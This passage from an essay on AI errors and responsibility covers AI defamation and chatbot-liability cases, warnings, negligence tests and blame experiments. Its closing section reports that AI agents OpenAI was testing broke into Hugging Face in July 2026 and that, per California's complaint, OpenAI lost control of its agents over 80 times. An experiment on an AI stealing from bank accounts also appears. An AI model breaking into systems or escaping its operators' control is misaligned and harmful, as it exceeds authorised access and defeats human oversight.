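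A lack of ability is itself a limitation, so tracing a wrong answer to a known limitation does not by itself show that the answer was no failure of ability. An English speaker who knows no Mandarin would understand a Mandarin sentence if he learned the language, but he cannot understand it now. Similarly, if a hospital's model misreads a 7 because it was trained on too few examples, more examples would correct the answer by giving the model an ability it lacked. But if the model misreads the 7 because the hospital shrank the image until the digit blurred, and the same model reads the full-sized image correctly, the error does not show that it cannot read that style of 7.

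Passing the counterfactual test is therefore not enough to excuse a failure. Millière and Rathkopf add a useful condition, that the obstacle must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Their main example concerns puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required the models to count positions in the alphabet, which they did badly without tools. If so, the failures are weak evidence about analogical reasoning. But the same weakness would not excuse a model that miscounted separated letters, since people use that task to test counting.

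The test is also better evidence about error rates than about single answers. GPT-4o mini counted 45.7 percent of the shorter run-together strings correctly, so sharing tokens did not always cause a mistake. When the model miscounts a string, asking again with the letters separated gives some evidence of the cause, but the model might have counted the original string correctly on a second attempt.

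### Human visual illusions

Scientists can also explain some human mistakes by a mechanism that works well. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) studied patterns that seem to move at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. Their model of vision assumes only that the eye's measurements contain noise and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a pattern's speed is lower than the measured speed, especially when the measurement is noisy.

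A simplified version shows why. Suppose that speeds in the world cluster around zero with variance P (a measure of how widely they spread), and that the noise in a measurement has variance N. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate from a measured speed m is:

estimate = m × P / (P + N)

Let P be 100 and the measured speed 10. The estimate is 8 for a clear pattern with N = 25 and 5 for a faint one with N = 100. No other rule would have a smaller average squared error across all the patterns a person sees, but a faint pattern that is really moving at 10 will look half as fast as it is.

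In a commentary published with the study, Geisler and Daniel Kersten observed that people usually blame such illusions on imprecise machinery in the brain. The study suggests instead that a rational visual system would produce many of them. Once the mechanism is known, the illusion is no longer a reason to think human vision is badly built, but the perceived speed is still wrong. Weiss and colleagues describe people as "seeing incorrect velocities", and a driver who pulled out in fog because an approaching car looked slow would have misjudged its speed.

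A language model might say that "strawberry" has two r's, even if it would have counted three with the letters separated. This limitation may refute the inference that the model cannot count, but its answer is still incorrect.

The hardest objection to answer is that the model never received the user's question. If a person mishears "strawberry" as "raspberry" and says that it has three r's, she has correctly answered a different question from the one she was asked. Perhaps a model that receives codes for "st", "raw" and "berry" has also received a different question, so its answer is not a wrong answer to the user's.

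But the codes identify the word completely, so the model did receive the question, though in a form that made the letters hard to recover. If someone mishears a question and gives the wrong answer for the word we meant, we still correct her answer, even if we do not conclude that she is bad at spelling. The objection works better for the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs and a boat that holds three. The graders asked for a solution that did not exist, so a model that answered "this is impossible" would have been right.

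## Whether warning people about a flaw changes the verdict on an output

ChatGPT comes with a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should "check important information". A company sued over a false answer can cite such a notice to argue that nobody should have taken the answer as fact. The notice cannot make a false answer correct, but it may change what the answer asserts, how far a reader may rely on it and whether the company is liable. Courts in the United States and Germany have disagreed about how much a warning matters.

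### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He already had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint, which sets out the claims. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, and it replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it. After several more attempts, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused its treasurer and chief financial officer, identified as Mark Walters, of embezzlement.

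Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who had acted as a spokesman for the foundation. He was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody in it had accused him of anything.

Riehl had good reasons to doubt the summary. He sat on the foundation's board and knew what the lawsuit was about. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before. OpenAI's terms of use warned that output might be inaccurate, and ChatGPT had given him a knowledge cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

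Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court let the case go ahead at first, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

The first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about someone. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way, because OpenAI gave general warnings and ChatGPT had said it could not open the link. She also found that Riehl had not believed the summary.

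The second was that Walters had not shown fault. He needed to prove at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would have, but he offered no evidence of what that care would have involved. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took. She also classified Walters as a public figure on gun rights. He therefore had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he could not.

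The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires for such damages.

None of these grounds implies that the summary was correct. Cason herself described it as "mistaken output".

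### How much depended on this reader

Suppose a donor with no connection to the foundation had asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit, believed the answer and cancelled a donation. The second ground would be unaffected, but the first would be weaker, because the donor would not have had a copy of the complaint or any experience of ChatGPT's fabrications. She would still have known that ChatGPT could not open the link. If she had instead used a newer chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources, she would have had only the general notice. Cason did not have to decide whether a general notice is enough.

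The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks that such lawsuits have no future if disclaimers alone can defeat them. He also thinks Walters's case was too weak to teach us much. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises news organisations, similarly notes that the ruling was one trial court's view on unusual facts. It asks what would happen if many people received an output, if they believed or repeated it, or if it cost someone money.

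In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters answered the disclaimers by comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison suits the notice in the terms of use, since a gossip who begins every story this way is still spreading stories. It is less fair to what ChatGPT told Riehl about the link, because a gossip who admitted that she could not open the letter she was describing would have given her listener a reason to ignore that particular story.

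OpenAI argued that no reasonable person could take the output as fact. AEI, a Washington think tank, compares this with a magazine's defence of its offensive parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. The magazine won in the US Supreme Court because readers could tell that the parody was a joke. OpenAI's argument is odd by comparison, because people read a parody for amusement, whereas Riehl asked for a summary to find out what the lawsuit said, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for requests like his.

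Later American cases have not resolved how much a general disclaimer matters. In April 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The parties settled four months later, so no court ruled on the merits. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine, Bing, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, but the court sent the dispute to arbitration.

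Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, could be a better test. Google's search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and Wolf River says that customers left after reading this. If it can prove that, it will have readers who believed the output and losses that followed, both of which Walters lacked. Haynes Boone reported that the parties were still arguing over whether a state or federal court should hear the case.

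Starbuck also sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Bard made up sexual assault accusations against him, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Her decision does not show that Starbuck will win, since Walters's case also survived a motion to dismiss before he lost.

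Among other questions, Adams left open whether a chatbot's answers can be evidence about the chatbot. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. He is therefore asking the court to take some of its answers seriously while complaining that others were lies. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the software could examine its own programming.

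### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer who believed a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied within a week, but got no refund because the airline did not accept applications after travel.

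Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

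The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms, but it did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

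The decision does not mention any notice that the chatbot might be wrong. But Air Canada had put the correct rule one click away, which was more useful than a general notice, and it was still held liable. A notice might have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot less reasonable. However, people ask an airline's chatbot about fares because they expect the airline to know its own rules, and the chatbot saves them no trouble if they must read the page as well.

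The case is a limited guide to language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody argued that such errors were unavoidable. The tribunal is also a small-claims body whose rulings do not bind other courts.

### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have directly considered whether people discount a statement because a machine produced it. In LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court heard an application against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. In August 2025, Grok's account on the social network X had listed an association among German organisations that depended heavily on state money. The association denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence that it had.

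The court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. It saw no reason to think that users of X would discount a post as a factual claim merely because an AI system wrote it. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok's output described them as based on facts. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account.

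In May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher and a related company to other firms they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention either company.

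Google argued that users could see from the links that the overview summarised other people's pages, and that they knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court accepted that users could check the links and might even know they should. But it held that people do not normally escape liability for a statement just because others could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a headline that makes a complete claim must be acceptable on its own. The overview also made a complete claim, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable.

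The judges added that Google's argument undermined its own account of why overviews are useful. If everyone knew that an overview was unreliable and had to open every link to check it, the overview would save them little work. Air Canada faced the same problem, which applies to any product whose selling point is that people don't have to look things up themselves.

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two minor points. Google disputed the ruling in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

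The contrast with Georgia comes partly from what the claimants asked for. Walters had to prove fault because he wanted money. The German claimants asked for an order that the companies stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. Cason's second and third grounds would therefore have been irrelevant in Munich.

The courts still differ on whose understanding of an output matters. Cason asked how a reasonable person in Riehl's position would understand it, which made everything Riehl knew relevant. The Munich court asked how an unbiased and sensible public would understand it. A company's warnings count for more under Cason's approach, at least when the only reader is well informed. But the Munich court did not have to consider an overview with a prominent warning in its text, and such a warning might have made a difference.

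### Accuracy under data protection law

Cason's first ground would not help a company under a law that applies regardless of what readers believe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data.

noyb (2025), a privacy organisation based in Vienna, used this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. The story did, however, include his real home town and the correct number of sons, which would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

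OpenAI warns in its terms of use that output may "not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". In its complaint, noyb treats this disclaimer as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy rule. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), one of its lawyers says that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

A warning cannot replace a legal duty, but noyb is too quick to infer a violation from the disclaimer. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, and a company can take all of them and still expect some false output. The disclaimer does not show whether OpenAI took them. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that adding online search had since improved its accuracy. According to noyb, ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but the false data may still be inside the model.

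IAPP's *GDPR complaint filed over alleged AI chatbot 'hallucination'* (2024) reports on an earlier noyb complaint, made to the Austrian authority in April 2024, about a wrong date of birth for noyb's own founder. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could block the date from appearing in reply to certain prompts but could not correct it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as the lead authority on Holmen's complaint. About ten months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending on its case page, with the last update dated 30 June 2025.

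Holmen's case shows that the verdict on an output can depend on whom a law protects. As far as anyone knows, only Holmen received the story, and he knew it was false. By Cason's reasoning, the output could hardly have defamed him, because its reader did not believe it. But the GDPR requires data about a person to be accurate whether or not anyone is misled.

### Warnings and unsafe products

The European Union's new product liability directive, which defines a defect by the safety the public may expect, comes closest to a general rule on warnings. According to recital 31, a warning "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". Under the same recital, courts should consider foreseeable misuse, such as by someone whose concentration lapses while using a machine. A company that asks people to check every answer should therefore expect that some will stop checking.

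Warnings can still matter under the recital, because an instruction can sometimes remove a danger. If the hospital's supplier had clearly restricted its model to printed prescriptions, and hospitals could easily follow that restriction, a court might find the model safe enough for the use it was sold for. The word "otherwise" in the recital leaves room for a warning to help determine whether a product is defective. But once a court has found that the public may expect better, the company's warning that its product is worse does not change that finding.

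This rule would matter for the patient who received 1 mg, but it would not have helped Walters, Moffatt or the Munich publishers, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss.

### What a warning can do, and for whom

The best argument for giving weight to warnings is that they can change what an output asserts. If the hospital's model had printed "1 mg" with a mark against the digit and a request to check the original, the transcription would still be incorrect. But the order would show a pharmacist that the dose was in doubt, instead of presenting 1 mg as the doctor's dose.

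AEI thinks the outcome in Walters encourages companies to be open about problems with their products. If courts gave warnings no weight, companies would have less reason to provide them, and users would know less about what they were using.

These arguments support specific warnings much better than general ones. A notice that appears under every answer cannot help anyone tell a false answer from a true one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 5 of them false, and each takes 10 minutes to check. A user who obeys a general notice must spend 1,000 minutes to find the 5 false answers, or 200 minutes each. If the chatbot instead marks 10 answers as doubtful, including 4 of the false ones, the user can find those 4 in 100 minutes, or 25 minutes each, and only 1 of the other 90 answers is false. Few people will spend 1,000 minutes, so the general notice mostly leaves them to choose between trusting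 everything and not using the chatbot.

The maker of the hospital's model knew which style of 7 the model misread. A general notice, such as "This software may misread some digits," would have kept that knowledge from the hospital. The maker could instead have described the style and advised the hospital to check every 1 in the model's output against the original when the doctor writes 7s that way. This warning would have let the hospital protect its patients. If the hospital had ignored it, the hospital would share the blame for the wrong dose.

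A warning also may not reach the people an output affects. Walters and the Munich publishers had not asked for the answers about them, and the patient never saw the software. A company can reply that a warning protects such people indirectly, by stopping readers from believing or repeating a falsehood. This happened with Riehl, whose doubts kept the accusation out of print. But that protection fails if a reader ignores the warning or passes the statement on without it. Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and prints its false answer that the police once arrested him for drunk driving. The newspaper's readers would not see the chatbot's warning.

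### What evidence about users would show

Much of this disagreement is about how people read AI answers, and the courts have had little evidence about that. Cason had the testimony of one journalist. The judges in Hamburg and Munich relied on their own view of what users would think and cited no survey or experiment.

An experiment could compare three groups of ordinary users. The first would see a chatbot's answers with no warning, the second with a general notice, and the third with individual answers marked as doubtful. All three would get the same mix of true and false answers and use them for a practical task, such as writing a short profile of a stranger. Researchers would count how many false statements each group copied, how many answers it checked and how many true statements it left out.

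If the general notice made people copy far fewer falsehoods, Cason's conclusion about Riehl would apply to many other readers, and companies would have a strong case for relying on such notices. If people copied almost as many falsehoods as they did without it, the notice would protect the company in court but not the people the chatbot describes. The notice might also make readers reject true and false statements equally often. They would then be more cautious but no better at telling the two apart, which would give the people described some protection but make the chatbot less useful.

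The experiment would have to run for weeks, because people may heed a notice on the first day and overlook it by the hundredth answer. Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that as people trust AI more, they will check its answers less, despite disclaimers. If so, a notice would work worst on the most reliable chatbots, where users are also most likely to believe the rare false statements. Companies have other useful evidence, such as how often people open the links under a search summary before leaving the page.

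Even good evidence about how users respond to warnings would not settle the whole dispute. It would not affect Holmen's complaint, since the GDPR's accuracy rule applies whether or not anyone believed the story. "Reasonable reader" is also partly a standard of how people ought to read, so a court could find that nine in ten users ignored a notice and still call them careless. That judgment would be hard to defend if the company had advertised its chatbot as a way to get answers without looking them up.

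## Whether knowing about a flaw lessens or increases responsibility

A company that warns its customers about a flaw also shows that it knew of it. The maker of the hospital's model could argue that this knowledge calls for leniency, because it understood the product's limits and every product of this kind has some. The patient could argue that it calls for severity, because the maker sold the model anyway. Both can accept that the order for 1 mg was wrong and still disagree about the maker's conduct.

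### Bugs that nobody answers for

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) warned that as computers took over more work, more harm would occur without anyone taking responsibility for it. She relied on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and the conduct that caused it was faulty. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van is not to blame because the driving was not faulty, while someone who speeds down an empty street has driven badly but caused no harm.

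Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. A system may have so many contributors that nobody can tell who caused the harm. People may blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Companies may claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Programmers may call an error a "bug", a word she used for mistakes in modelling, design and coding.

Calling an error a bug weakens the claim that anyone's conduct was faulty. Programmers describe bugs as "inevitable", and if nobody could have prevented an error, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Nissenbaum thought people had come to accept bugs as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". But even if all large programs have bugs, a particular bug may have been easy to prevent, just as a surgeon who did not wash his hands cannot excuse an infection by saying that all hospitals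 have some.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated this analysis in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They think machine learning has made the excuse more believable, because some errors really do seem to come from its statistical nature. In their hypothetical example, tests predict that a model for detecting skin cancer will be right 94 percent of the time. If it is, its developers can say that every misclassification was expected. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug.

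The developers can also switch between these answers. If the model misses a patient's cancer and she doesn't accept the error rate as an explanation, they can call her result a bug. If she rejects that too, they can say the model is performing to its specification.

A skin cancer model that is 94 percent accurate would give 600 out of 10,000 patients a wrong result. If 5 percent of the patients have skin cancer, a program that told everyone they were healthy would be right 95 percent of the time and would miss every cancer. Knowing that a model was 94 percent accurate, as expected, therefore does very little to show whether anyone should have released it. Cooper and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat such an error rate as a fixed property of the system, when it results from human decisions.

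Views about which errors are inevitable also change. As programming tools improved, some bugs that once seemed unavoidable came to look like careless work. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have accepted discrimination by learned models as inherent to the technology. Instead, many blamed biased training data and developed methods to correct for it. This is a reason to ask what a company tried before it called an error inevitable, though it does not show that every error can be corrected.

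### Reasons to blame a maker less

By Feinberg's analysis, a company can know that its product will cause harm without being to blame. A doctor who has worked for 20 years knows that she will probably misdiagnose somebody this year, but she does nothing wrong by going to work. The developers of a cancer detector may be in the same position if they have done what they reasonably can and the remaining errors would cost too much to remove.

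A flawed system may also be better than the alternative. Suppose the hospital's typists get 20 doses wrong in every 10,000 and the model gets 8 wrong, all of them sevens written in one doctor's style. Without the model, 12 more patients would receive a wrong dose. The maker could fairly cite this to justify selling the model.

However, the hospital could have typists enter this doctor's orders and leave the rest to the model. If the doctor writes 500 of the 10,000 orders, the typists would get about 1 of those wrong, so the total would fall from 8 wrong doses to about 1. The comparison with typists justifies using the model, but not on handwriting it is known to misread. The hospital can only divide the work this way if the maker tells it about the flaw.

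Another reason for leniency is that blaming companies for known flaws can punish them for recording flaws honestly. A company that tests its product thoroughly will produce a long record of flaws that an injured person's lawyer can later use in court, while a company that barely tests will have no such record. If people blamed companies only for flaws they knew about, companies would be safer not looking. This is a serious objection to measuring blame by knowledge alone, and the usual answer is to blame companies equally for flaws they should have known about.

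### Reasons to blame a maker more

Knowing about a flaw can make someone responsible for harm that would otherwise be an accident. In 1955, Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. He could not control the car during the seizure, but New York's highest court held in 1956 that prosecutors could try him for criminal negligence because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures.

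The maker of the hospital's model is in a similar position. It could not intervene when the model read the doctor's 7, but it had earlier decided to sell a model that it knew would misread such digits. The patient's complaint is about that decision, so saying that the model did what its training led it to do does not answer it.

People sometimes argue that humans are responsible for a system's output by denying that the software was wrong. A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argued that an algorithm used to grade British school students almost certainly had not made a mistake, because it did exactly what people had told it to do with the data it had. The editorial concluded that the people who specified the algorithm were responsible and should not be able to shift the blame to a machine, a conclusion one can accept while still calling the grades wrong.

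A common argument that makers are not responsible for what their learning machines do does not apply to known flaws. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers may be unable to do either, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

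Matthias's argument relies on widely accepted conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists conditions that include a causal connection between a person and an outcome, usually with some control over the outcome, and knowledge of the possible consequences. The maker of the hospital's model knew which digits it would misread and could have retrained it or sent those digits to a person. A known design flaw therefore doesn't create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes.

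The developers of the skin-cancer model can predict about 600 errors in 10,000 patients, but not which patients the model will get wrong. This does not excuse them, because blame does not require knowing who will be harmed. A man who drops bricks from a roof onto a crowded street is to blame even though he cannot say whom he will hit. Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine behaves in a way that nobody had reason to expect, though even then one can ask why its makers released a machine whose behaviour they could not predict.

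Knowledge can also be spread across a company. An engineer may have found the misread sevens, a manager may have set the release date, and a salesman may have promised accurate copies. Perhaps none of them both knew about the flaw and could have stopped the sale. Nissenbaum described this as the problem of many hands, but it seems a poor excuse for the company, which decides whether its engineers' test results reach the people who approve releases.

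### Learned Hand's test

American judges have a rough method for deciding whether somebody should have taken a precaution. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, it is negligent to omit the precaution when:

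B < P × L

Suppose a company's model produces 2 million outputs a year. A flaw causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, and each case costs the injured person $50,000. The flaw will harm about 200 people a year, at a total cost of $10 million. If a complete fix costs $3 million, the company is negligent not to make it.

The relevant loss is only the part the precaution would prevent. If the $3 million fix stopped a fifth of the cases, it would save $2 million, and omitting it would not be negligent. The fix becomes worthwhile once it prevents more than 30 percent of the harm. Any new harm it causes must be subtracted from the savings, such as the cost of overdoses if retraining made the hospital's model misread some ones as sevens.

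Knowledge of the flaw changes the estimate of P. Suppose careful tests lead the company to estimate that the flaw causes harm in 1 of 100,000 outputs. The expected loss is $1 million, so it is reasonable not to spend $3 million on a fix. If customers' reports then show that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises to $10 million and the same decision becomes negligent. Each further month of delay adds about $830,000 of expected harm. Better information can also help the company. If the true rate turned out to be 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the company could defend leaving the flaw alone.

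Knowing where a flaw lies can also make precautions cheaper. Warning customers about this style of 7 might cost the hospital's supplier only a few thousand dollars, and it wouldn't need to improve how its model reads every digit. The supplier's knowledge therefore increases its responsibility by making the harm more foreseeable and the remedy cheaper.

The negligence test still applies to a company that refuses to look for flaws. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has the $10 million flaw, and a $100,000 test would find it. If the test finds the flaw, the company can spend $3 million to prevent $10 million of harm, a gain of $7 million. The expected gain from testing is therefore $700,000, seven times the cost of the test. Skipping the test would be negligent, even though the company would not know about the flaw.

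The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. If the fix cost $12 million instead of $3 million, the company would not be negligent, but 200 people would still each lose $50,000, and they may never have agreed to the risk or benefited from the product. For many such harms, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. They argue that it would move the "bad luck" from victims to those best able to prevent harm. Under strict liability, the company would owe $10 million whether or not it should have fixed the flaw, and it would still have a reason to make any fix that cost less than the harm.

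The formula also requires putting a dollar value on injuries such as a lost leg. It treats 200 losses of $50,000 as equal to one loss of $10 million, and it does not distinguish a company that misjudged a risk from one that understood the risk and ignored it. American courts do make that distinction, because they can award punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety.

Even a company that fails Hand's test may not have to pay. American negligence law generally also requires a duty of care, proof that the careless conduct caused the harm, a close enough connection between them and actual damage, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

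### Whether an explanation makes people blame less

How knowing about a flaw should affect blame is a separate question from how it affects people's judgments in practice. Researchers have studied a similar question about human offenders. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (*The double-edged sword*, 2012) gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a convict diagnosed with psychopathy. Some judges also read expert testimony about a biological mechanism that causes the condition.

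The testimony reduced the average sentence from 13.93 years to 12.83, about 8 percent. *The mis-use of Science* (2012), a blog post that quotes the study's abstract, reports that it also raised the share of judges who listed mitigating factors from 29.7 to 47.8 percent. But 86.7 percent of judges listed aggravating factors. Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It* adds that the testimony had more influence when the defence presented it, and that judges still considered the convict morally and legally responsible.

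An explanation can lessen blame and still justify stronger precautions. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* found that when ordinary people chose sentences in an experiment, brain-based evidence of an impulse control disorder led to shorter prison terms but longer terms of involuntary hospital treatment. Real courts may respond differently. *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing*, which examined criminal cases in New South Wales, found that neuroscience contributed to the sentence in fewer than half of them, and when it did, it supported leniency much more often than severity.

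These findings do little to excuse companies that make flawed software, because a company chooses its model's training data, while a psychopath did not design his own brain. If a mechanism lessens anyone's blame, it should be the model's rather than the company's. The hospital would still have good reason to stop using the model, much as participants in the sentencing experiment chose longer hospital treatment.

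Experiments about AI have mostly tested how people divide blame among those involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that made money for its user by stealing from bank accounts. Three groups of just over 50 people read different versions, in which the user or the AI chose the goal and the means. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

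| Who chose the goal and the means | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | User's ability to foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to steal, and they blamed users more when the users could foresee the harm. This fits the view that knowledge increases responsibility, but it is only indirect evidence because users who could foresee the theft had also ordered it. When a later experiment added the AI's developer to the story, participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm and the user less of one, but their view of the AI's part did not change.

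*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* describes an experiment in which people read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put many patients in hospital. Participants assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the story described the AI as an agent or as an instrument. A company that tells the public "the model decided" may therefore be influencing who gets the blame.

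Blame placed on a machine can end up falling on other people. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be legally at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

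Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. They call this blame leakage, and even a little of it can matter. If a victim has lost $100,000 and a jury finds her 1 percent at fault, the usual American rule reduces her compensation by $1,000, while an older rule, contributory negligence, leaves her with no compensation.

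When shown how the money would be divided, participants rarely changed their answers enough to avoid such a result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow remedy of letting victims recover their full compensation from anyone who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care.

None of these experiments compared a company that knew about a flaw with one that did not. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which studied a fictional legal decision, notes that people's judgments might also change if researchers told them explicitly that the AI had lacked crucial information. Testing that would show whether explaining an AI's mistake affects blame more like the testimony about psychopathy, which lowered it slightly, or like Decina's knowledge of his seizures.

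### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them without adequate containment or oversight. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, and so rejects in advance any defence based on a responsibility gap.

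California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hand's formula would not decide the case, which is not an ordinary negligence claim, but much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. The complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that it has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

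As part of its case against OpenAI, California says that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings are fair evidence that OpenAI understood the general danger, but treating every such warning as an admission would discourage companies from publishing them. California's case is stronger where it alleges that OpenAI promised safeguards it did not have, since the company could have avoided that charge by being more honest.

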